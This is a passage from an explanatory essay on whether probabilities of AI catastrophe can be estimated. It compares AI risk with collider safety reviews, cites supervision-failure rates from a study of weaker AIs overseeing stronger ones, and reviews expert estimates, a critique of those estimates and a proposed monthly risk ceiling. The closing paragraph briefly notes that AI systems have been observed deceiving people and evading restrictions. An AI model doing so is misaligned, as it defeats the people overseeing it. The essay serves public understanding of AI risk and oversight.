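The paper's main text does not contain the 90% figure. It reports how often weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four simplified games. At one fixed gap in ability, supervision failed between 86% and 91% of the time in three of the games and 48% in the other. Engels and colleagues described the work as a first small step and wanted to repeat it in more realistic settings before using the results to estimate the risk. Compton's colleagues could calculate how fast burning air would lose energy, but these games do not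 provide a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape.

The paper also considers repeated attempts to control new systems, where any failure is permanent. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven attempts. At a risk of three in a million, that would take about 230,000 attempts.

Other experts' estimates vary widely. Axios reported 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considered a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since some people mean only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gave 10 to 20% but said that anyone giving such a number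 is "really just making a wild guess". Engels and colleagues had listed him in 2025 among those who thought loss of control was the default outcome if people built superintelligence. This may not conflict with his estimate, because it assumes that superintelligence exists.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not act on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events or a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasters have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so they have to rely on judgement.

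In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. For experienced forecasters, the middle half ranged from almost zero to 1%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary events also can't show whether their 1% estimate of the risk from AI should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

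They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about his own figures, since most of the people he discussed them with were already concerned. This is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but it does not show that the risk is low. Nobody can be confident that the risk is one in a million if the available evidence cannot distinguish that from 1%.

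### A ceiling set by rule

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested imposing a ceiling rather than trying to discover one. Each leading AI company would have a limit on the existential risk it may run, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether companies could meet such a limit without falling too far behind their rivals. In the paper's main scenario, which relies on the forecasting group's own judgements, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control. Without further safety research, the most advanced model would exceed the monthly limit by a factor of about 57.

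Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times to close that gap. But Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. A limit of this kind sets the acceptable level of risk but doesn't show that the actual risk is below it, and assessors could enforce it only if they could estimate the risk.

The rule would also be very lenient by the standards of the collider debate. At 1% a month, the risk would add up to about 11% over a year. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, each month at the limit would mean an expected 80 million deaths, whereas Kent thought no government would accept 120 expected deaths for RHIC.

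### Does a risk without a ceiling deserve attention?

Sceptics can take the lack of a bound as a reason to give the feared catastrophe no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would respond to an unexplained estimate of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that estimate without evidence, and an estimate of AI risk is no more credible just because an expert offers it.

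In the collider reviews, physicists dismissed strangelets because they had a theory and several bounds on the risk, not just because nobody had seen one. If AI risk has no such theory or bounds, it can't be dismissed on the same grounds.

The sceptics are right about the numbers, but their argument does not justify ignoring the danger. By the same reasoning, Brookhaven could have ignored strangelets in the summer of 1999, before the panel had done its calculations. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because companies are building increasingly capable AI systems and researchers have already seen some of them deceive people and evade restrictions. Those observations are evidence about the mechanism people fear, although they do not give a probability.
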